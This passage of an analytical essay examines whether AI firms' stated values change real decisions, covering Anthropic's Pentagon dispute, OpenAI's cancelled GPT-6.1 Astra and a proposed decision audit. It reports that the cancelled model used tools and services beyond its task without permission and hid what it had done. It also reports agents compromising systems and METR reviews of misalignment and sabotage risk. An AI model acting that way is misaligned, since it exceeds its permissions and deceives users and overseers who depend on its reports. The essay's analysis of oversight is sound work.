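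The emails also largely meet the fourth criterion. They date from the negotiations and link both limits to the refusal. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which a company only bargaining for better terms would be less likely to do. The emails' main weakness is that Anthropic wrote them to the Pentagon. Outsiders have not seen what Anthropic's executives said to one another before 26 February, and do not know whether anyone argued for signing.

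### Claude in the Iran campaign

The US and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's ban. The American military kept using Claude in the campaign through the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the defence contractor Palantir, and Bloomberg Government reported on 6 March that it was still doing so. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

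Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). If a human did decide each time, the campaign stayed within Anthropic's limit on weapons.

This shows how narrow Anthropic's limit is. It requires a human decision but, as the courts describe it, sets no minimum for how long the human must have or how much they must check. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 20 officers had shared the approvals that day, each would have had almost half an hour per target, but if two had shared them, each would have had less than three minutes. Someone who worries about autonomous weapons because machines make mistakes about whom to kill would worry about a hurried approval for much the same reason.

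An episode from before the sanctions fits this reading. An Anthropic executive asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Michael cited this as a sign of hostility, and the D.C. Circuit described it as a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use. But in Lin's court, the government did not contest that Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Amodei also said publicly that the company had never objected to any particular military operation.

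Anthropic could not have enforced a broader limit, or even the two it had, because it cannot see what the military asks Claude to do and has no technical means of stopping a model it has already delivered. If the Pentagon had signed on Anthropic's terms, the company would have kept its commitment on paper but would have had to trust the Pentagon to observe the limits.

### How strong the Anthropic case is

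There is strong evidence that the two limits changed Anthropic's decision. The company had declared them in advance, at least one close rival signed, the expected loss was large, and the emails connect the limits to the decision. The evidence for a wider concern about military uses of AI is weak, because Anthropic accepted nearly everything else the Pentagon wanted. The refusal also provides little evidence about Anthropic's other commitments, because the company published the policy that dropped its pause pledge on 24 February, the same day as Hegseth's ultimatum.

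The document most likely to change this verdict is the last draft contract that Anthropic sent before 4 March. On that morning, a day after the formal designation, Michael had seen the draft and wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon may have been about to give way. But if Anthropic's draft would have allowed either use in milder terms, the public refusal would look more like a bargaining position and would be weak evidence.

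### The model that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in early September 2026 and expected to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The newer model was supposed to be much better at working without human help. On 28 September, after The Wall Street Journal broke the news, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

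Internal testing had found that the model did not follow its operators' instructions closely enough, and that it used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task without asking permission. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model also showed "higher levels of deception", which included trying to hide what it had or hadn't done. These faults make each other worse in a model that people would leave alone with their email and files, because a user who wasn't watching would have to rely on the model's own report.

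OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained the decision to the press. Gangwar does not say who made the decision, so it is unclear whether Jain's team could have stopped the launch alone or whether senior executives took the team's advice.

OpenAI does only moderately well on the first criterion. It has talked about safety for years, but "the bar" is much more specific, and outsiders can't tell from Jain's explanation where it was or whether OpenAI had set it before seeing the results.

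OpenAI does better on the second. It had planned an October release and could have announced the model at its developer conference on 29 September, so it clearly had an option to give up. How much it gave up is less clear. On 17 November, the research group Epoch AI published tests of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), so customers waited at most seven weeks for a newer Astra model. OpenAI chooses its own version numbers, so GPT-6.2 may even be the cancelled model with its faults repaired, in which case the release was delayed rather than cancelled.

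OpenAI has not said how much it expected the wait to cost. It could still sell GPT-6 Astra, so the only sales it lost were the extra ones an upgrade would have brought. If those sales were worth $100 million a month in profit, a figure invented for illustration, seven weeks would come to about $160 million. OpenAI also lost a headline product for its conference and gave competitors a little time. These losses were modest for a company that had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before.

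### Incidents and investigators as rival causes

OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to hold the model back. Few businesses want to pay for an agent that ignores instructions and hides what it has done, and those that bought one might have stopped trusting the rest of OpenAI's products.

The timing made a release even more dangerous, because OpenAI's agents had compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face only a few months earlier. A similar incident, caused by a model that OpenAI knew to exceed its instructions, would have been very hard to defend. The Federal Trade Commission had also begun investigating OpenAI and Anthropic that summer for possible breaches of consumer protection law, and reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency confirmed its subpoenas only in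 October, but if OpenAI already knew of the investigation in September, its lawyers would have seen that investigators might read the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*), so a scandal would have come at a bad time.

These pressures can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI kept launching models under most of them. GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna all came out in September, after the company learned how serious the summer's incidents were. The public and legal climate was much the same for GPT-6.1 Astra as it had been for Sol and Luna a week earlier. The obvious difference is the test results, so the decision very probably depended on them. Without the tests, the model would probably have gone on sale in October.

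That is to OpenAI's credit, and its commitment to testing did change a decision. But we can't tell from this why bad results were enough to stop the launch. Executives would have cancelled the model whether they cared about safety or feared lawsuits, angry customers and a spoiled share sale, so the case does poorly on the third criterion.

It does poorly on the fourth as well. The only public evidence of OpenAI's reasons is what the company told journalists on the day the story came out, when it had a strong incentive to present the cancellation as responsible. If OpenAI made the decision expecting that nobody outside would hear of it, that would count somewhat in its favour, but outsiders don't know what it expected.

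The evidence that safety testing changed this launch is fairly strong, but the evidence that OpenAI put safety ahead of its commercial interests is weak. The launch review for GPT-6.2 Astra could strengthen or weaken the case for the second claim. If the new model did much better than the cancelled one on the same deception tests, and met a standard that OpenAI had written down before September, then the company kept to its standard and waited until a model met it. If GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than the cancelled model, then OpenAI lowered its standard within seven weeks.

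## Building the tests into audits of AI governance

Anthropic's last draft contract and OpenAI's launch review for GPT-6.2 Astra would answer many questions about both companies, but outsiders can't read them. An audit is the usual way to get access to such documents. Few AI auditors ask for them, because they mostly check products and procedures rather than decisions.

### What auditors check now

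One of the best-known methods comes from Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, who designed a way for a company to audit its own AI products before launch. Most of the team worked at Google, including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. The audit starts from the company's declared principles and has five stages:

1. *Scoping*: the product team confirms in writing which principles apply, and the auditors consider whom the product could harm.
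2. *Mapping*: the auditors find out who worked on the product, interview them and begin a list of ways it could fail.
3. *Artifact collection*: they gather the documents that should already exist, such as descriptions of the training data.
4. *Testing*: they try to make the product fail in ways that would breach a principle, and rank the failures by likelihood and severity.
5. *Reflection*: they compare the results with the principles, agree on repairs with the engineers, and advise on whether to launch.

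Raji and colleagues illustrate this with two invented products. The first is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. It works badly for some groups of people, but the company could approve it after retraining the model on more varied faces. The second is a tool that screens families for child abuse. An error could separate a family or leave a child in danger, and the company might have to cancel the tool. Since both products are invented, they don't show that such an audit has ever stopped a real product.

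This method comes closer to examining decisions than most. The auditors compile a *design history file*, an idea borrowed from makers of medical devices, so that a reader can reconstruct the key decisions. But they check whether the product conforms to the principles, not whether the principles changed it. The auditors may also ask a product team to write missing documents after the fact, or write them themselves. This is sensible when the aim is to repair a product, but it undermines a test of values, because a memo written months after a decision is poor evidence of why managers made it. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit.

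Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed an outside firm's audit of the drug company AstraZeneca, which they observed for 12 months. AstraZeneca had published five principles for its use of AI in November 2020, and a year later it hired the firm to check how far its staff had adopted them. The audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 person-hours. The auditors interviewed managers, read sample documents and asked open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair. They did not test any AI system, which surprised some staff, including one who told the researchers, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

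For a test of values, the choice of projects was a bigger problem than the lack of technical tests. AstraZeneca had no complete list of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to pick the projects. A manager asked to suggest a project will probably not pick one that caused an argument. The auditors also couldn't see how outside suppliers had trained the systems AstraZeneca bought. AstraZeneca had set up a board to review high-risk uses of AI. An auditor interested in decisions would start with that board's cases, especially those where it had asked for something expensive.

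The approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams and gave business units a reason to set up procedures. One employee had to remind the team that they were not doing all this just for the audit. Mökander and Floridi did not measure whether the audit changed anyone's behaviour afterwards. They disclose that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate.

Companies that want a certificate usually turn to ISO/IEC 42001, an international AI management standard published in December 2023. To qualify, a company must write an AI policy, set objectives, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An accredited outside body then checks the documents, interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company follows its own system. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter check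 each year. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained one.

A certificate is some evidence that a company practises what it has written down, so it is more useful than a values page. But the company sets its own objectives and decides how much risk to accept, so it could assess and record the risks of every launch, accept them all and still keep its certificate.

### Outside evaluators at frontier developers

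The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index found that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". That autumn, the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the six-member team can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. Anthropic can still require the team to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

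METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's reports under other terms, so its work gives some idea of what difference access makes. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues in eight claims that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals it did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

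Jurkovic and colleagues saw only one non-public document, the internal version of the report. It contained examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. That counts a little in its favour, though blocking a critical review by a well-known evaluator would also have been embarrassing.

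Giving a reviewer more access can help the organisation under review. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument about automated research and found that the company had miscounted a survey response. METR also said it would probably have disagreed with the report if it had seen only the evidence published there, so the additional evidence helped Anthropic's case.

Access has not grown steadily either. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers had internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees, which was more than their colleagues had a year later. For a March 2026 review of a similar report, METR (2026) saw the unredacted text and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic.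 The companies could withdraw or redact information, but the final report did not need their approval. METR (2026) told its donors in June that the deeper access had let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

The drawback is that evaluators with more access may be able to publish less of their evidence. In November, METR's new team published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore had to take more on trust than with the October review, although METR knew far more by November.

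Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks evaluators should resist this as far as they can. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that publishing the evidence lets other scientists judge the evaluators too, and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra also warns against too much talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies' claims about safety are still too vague to confirm or refute. This is a strong objection to auditing claims about what a future model might do, but it applies much less to claims about decisions. Nobody can yet measure precisely how likely a model is to deceive its developer, but a company's files can show whether a reviewer objected on 3 March and whether the launch changed afterwards.

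In these reviews, METR was trying to establish how dangerous the models were, not whether Anthropic would have acted differently without its stated values. Evaluators with an employee's access could probably investigate both.

### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, developers of the most capable models must write a safety framework, explain to the EU's AI Office why each such model is safe enough to release, and assess at least once a year whether they have followed the framework. The assessment must include any breaches and the reasons for them.

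Measure 8.3 of the code also commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture. Its examples include leaders who explain the framework to staff, people who can challenge decisions about severe risks, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, anonymous surveys in which staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and internal reports that lead to action. A company could produce good survey results and a speech by the chief executive without changing a single launch. An auditor could come much closer to testing enacted values by counting how often people challenged decisions and recording what happened when they did. But these are only examples, and signatories don't have to report any such count.

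The code is still voluntary, but the duties behind it are legally binding. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate models itself.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change the framework materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about their compliance with the framework. A false statement is excused if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A court would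 therefore need to know what managers believed at the time, which would make the decision record central.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law doesn't require an outside audit. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it. Congress could also override the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked draft of a federal bill that would have displaced significant parts of state law. Anthropic had shared the draft with Congress.

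The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in any industry. It has long treated breaking a published privacy policy as deception, and it could treat a broken safety promise to customers the same way. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios then reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC was still gathering evidence at the end of that month, so the inquiries don't yet show that anyone broke the law.

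FTC investigators can compel a company to hand over emails, which no voluntary auditor can do, but they usually keep what they find confidential unless they bring a case. Consumer law also concerns what a company led its customers to believe. The FTC may therefore be unable to enforce a promise about how a developer uses a model internally, which may matter a great deal for safety but very little to customers.

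### A protocol for auditing decisions

None of these laws stops a company from letting an auditor test whether its values change its decisions. For example, if an AI company declares that "safety comes before speed", an auditor could test that value as follows.

1. *Turn the value into commitments.* Before anyone looks at particular cases, the auditor and the company agree in writing on what the value would have required. One version might be "we don't launch while a safety reviewer's serious objection is unresolved". The auditor uses the company's published text from the time of each decision, along with any stricter text it had recently replaced. If the company won't accept any version that it could fail, the auditor records the value as untestable.
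2. *List the conflict cases.* These can come from launch calendars, reviewers' objections, contracts under negotiation, refused requests for safety staff or computing power, and amendments to the safety policy itself. Papers from the time should show what managers expected each option to cost.
3. *Sample the decisions.* The auditor examines every case above a certain cost and picks others at random. The company doesn't choose any of them.
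4. *Read the decision record.* Two people separately note what the objection was, who could act on it and what happened next. A delay, a new safeguard or a dropped feature counts as a change, but a reworded launch document doesn't.
5. *Interview the objectors*, including those who have left. The auditor asks what would have satisfied them. Some will say that a colleague persuaded them they were wrong, in which case nobody overrode them.
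6. *Compare high and low pressure.* The auditor defines pressure in advance, for example as a rival's launch of a similar product within the previous 30 days, or a release date that the company has already promised to customers.
7. *Publish the results.* At a minimum, these are the number of cases on the list, how many the auditor examined, how many decisions changed, how many records were missing, and what the company asked the auditor to remove.

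The list of conflict cases is the easiest place to hide something, so the auditor should check it against a source that managers didn't compile for the audit. AI developers may soon have a good one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a plan to keep central logs of all critical AI development activities and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. An auditor could use logs like these to find a training run or internal release missing from the list, but not an unrecorded conversation.

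The work is feasible for a large company. If the auditors needed 30 hours to reconstruct each decision, 40 decisions would take 1,200 hours, much less time than AstraZeneca's audit took.

### A worked sample

Suppose the auditor examines 40 decisions to which a safety reviewer objected, half of them made under low pressure and half under high pressure. The objection changed 14 of the 20 low-pressure decisions (70%) and 5 of the 20 high-pressure ones (25%). The gap is 45 percentage points. Its *standard error*, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one random sample to another, is

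√(0.70 × 0.30 / 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 20) ≈ 0.14

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about 17 to 73 points. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that objections had less effect under pressure, but can't tell whether the difference was modest or very large. With 80 decisions in each group and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to about 31 to 59 points, but few companies will have that many contested launches in a year.

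Even this interval is valid only if the decisions were independent. If the 20 high-pressure cases all came from three launches, one stubborn executive could account for most of them, and the uncertainty would be much greater.

A more serious problem is that the objections themselves may have been weaker under pressure. Managers might accept every serious objection and reject every minor one, however busy they are. If 14 of the 20 low-pressure objections were serious, but only 5 of the 20 high-pressure ones, the auditor would see the same figures even though pressure had no effect on how managers treated an objection. This could easily happen, because reviewers with two days to examine a product may object to whatever they notice first, and the company may put only its best-tested products into a race with a rival.

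To deal with this, the auditor can ask outside specialists to grade each objection as serious or minor. The specialists should see the objection and the evidence behind it, but not the date or the outcome. The results might look like this:

| Objection | Low pressure: decisions changed | High pressure: decisions changed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 10 of 12 (83%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 53 points |
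| Minor | 4 of 8 (50%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 30 points |
| All | 14 of 20 (70%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 45 points |

Low-pressure objections were slightly more likely to be serious. If both groups had the same share of serious objections as the 40 decisions combined, the gap would be 43 points instead of 45, so the difference in seriousness explains very little of it here. The seven serious objections that failed under high pressure are the most interesting cases in the audit, and the auditor should study each one in detail.

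Grading can't solve every problem. Reviewers who expect to lose may stop objecting at busy times, or object only when they are certain. The objections made under high pressure would then be unusually strong, and the raw gap would understate the effect of pressure. Interviews may reveal some of the unrecorded concerns. A company could also have a good reason to reject a serious objection, such as a greater danger from delay. The comparison therefore doesn't show which decisions were wrong, only that pressure probably weakens the value's influence on them.

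### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to choose and pay their own private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of a different system at 473 plants. At about half of them, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The other plants kept the old system.

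Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which would be very unlikely if they were real. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

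The trial changed several things together, so it can't show whether random assignment, the source of the money or the repeat measurements mattered most. Its lesson is also harder to apply to AI governance, because deciding whether an objection "changed" a launch takes more judgement than measuring smoke, which has a true particle count that a second team can check with a probe in the same chimney. The nearest equivalent to that check would be a second team that recodes a random tenth of the decisions without seeing the first team's answers, with the rate of disagreement published alongside the results.

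Randomly assigning auditors to developers would be difficult because there are so few qualified auditors and frontier developers. A central fund would be easier. Developers could pay into it in proportion to their revenue, and a regulator or a board independent of them could choose the auditor and set the fee.

AI companies currently choose their own evaluators. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent, which it defines as holding no equity in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, it is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group to bring Claude to corporate customers, so Accenture has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. METR is funded by donations, which gives it more freedom. But it still needs Anthropic to grant it access,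 and an evaluator that expects to ask again next year may soften some of its wording.

### How a company could game the audit

A company that knows about the protocol can prepare for it. The simplest method is to stage a sacrifice, such as cancelling a product that the engineers had already given up on or publicly refusing a contract too small to matter. To catch this, the auditor needs forecasts written before anyone mentioned the value. It also helps to check whether the company made the same choice in similar cases that it never publicised.

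A sincere company can mislead in a milder way by choosing its best examples. In October 2026 the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine things that made it hard to tell what Anthropic stood for, including its huge deals for computing power and its weaker policy on pausing. Amodei replied with a list of acts from the past year that had helped safety but hurt the company, including strict filters against biological weapons, support for SB 53 and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, who reproduces both lists, agrees that these acts hurt Anthropic a lot, but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced the company into several of them. Even if every item is accurate, the lists can't settle the argument, because each man chose cases that supported his conclusion. If an auditor drew cases at random from a full list, Calvin and Amodei would both have to deal with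 the same ones.

Staff may also stop writing things down or let their messages be deleted, which makes it harder for an auditor to reconstruct decisions. In the 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the company for letting employees' chats be deleted automatically after a day, and for encouraging staff to copy lawyers into emails so that the company could claim legal privilege.

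The auditor should count decisions with missing records instead of dropping them. Suppose a company made 20 high-pressure decisions. The records show that objections changed 5 and failed to change 9, and the other 6 have no usable record. The true share of decisions changed by objections could be anywhere from 25% to 55%. Reporting the full range gives a company with good results a reason to keep better records. The audit could also require a one-page note on every contested launch, signed before the launch by both the decision-maker and the objector. These notes would be stiff and cautious, but they would make it hard for a manager to claim later that nobody had objected.

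Some secrecy is legitimate, because a launch file may describe how to get round a model's safeguards or contain technical methods useful to competitors. An auditor of decisions can publish the main result without these details, since a figure such as "5 of 20" reveals no trade secrets. That result is therefore easier to publish than METR's assessment of how quickly Anthropic's research was speeding up. Protecting the objectors is harder, and on a small safety team the auditor may have to combine several months' results or describe only the type of objection.

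Lawyers will also warn that if the audit finds that a company broke its own framework, the California attorney general or the FTC could use that finding against it. A cautious company will then prefer no audit, or one that its lawyers commission and keep privileged. Regulators could reduce the penalty for breaches that a company finds through an independent audit and publishes itself. They would need to keep inspecting, though, since the industrial sites that Short and Toffel studied kept their promises better under close monitoring.

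The hardest response to prevent is for companies to promise less. If promises bring legal risk and audits, a company can replace "we will not" with "we aim to", or move its strictest language into a document that the law doesn't cover. Calvin accuses Anthropic of something similar. SB 53 obliges the company to follow the framework it publishes under that law, and Calvin says that this "frontier compliance framework" is weaker than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and contains nothing binding about models used inside the company. Anthropic says that its policy concentrates on the most severe dangers, and that separate documents deal with the particular definitions in laws such as SB 53. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Both explanations may be sincere, but the state can still most easily enforce the weaker text. The ban on misleading statements might still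 cover a false claim about the stronger one.

An auditor who counted only broken promises would give the best marks to a company that promised nothing. The published results should therefore also show how many of a company's stated values are too vague to test and how many commitments it has withdrawn since the last audit. Legislators can limit both problems by fixing what a framework must contain, as SB 53 and the EU code partly do. Removing a claim is sometimes an improvement, because a company that deletes one it never lived up to has become more honest. To check whether the company has instead lowered its standards, the auditor can keep testing new decisions against the deleted text for another year. If the company's conduct stays the same, the text probably had little effect on it. If objections start to fail more often in similar cases, the text may have influenced earlier decisions.
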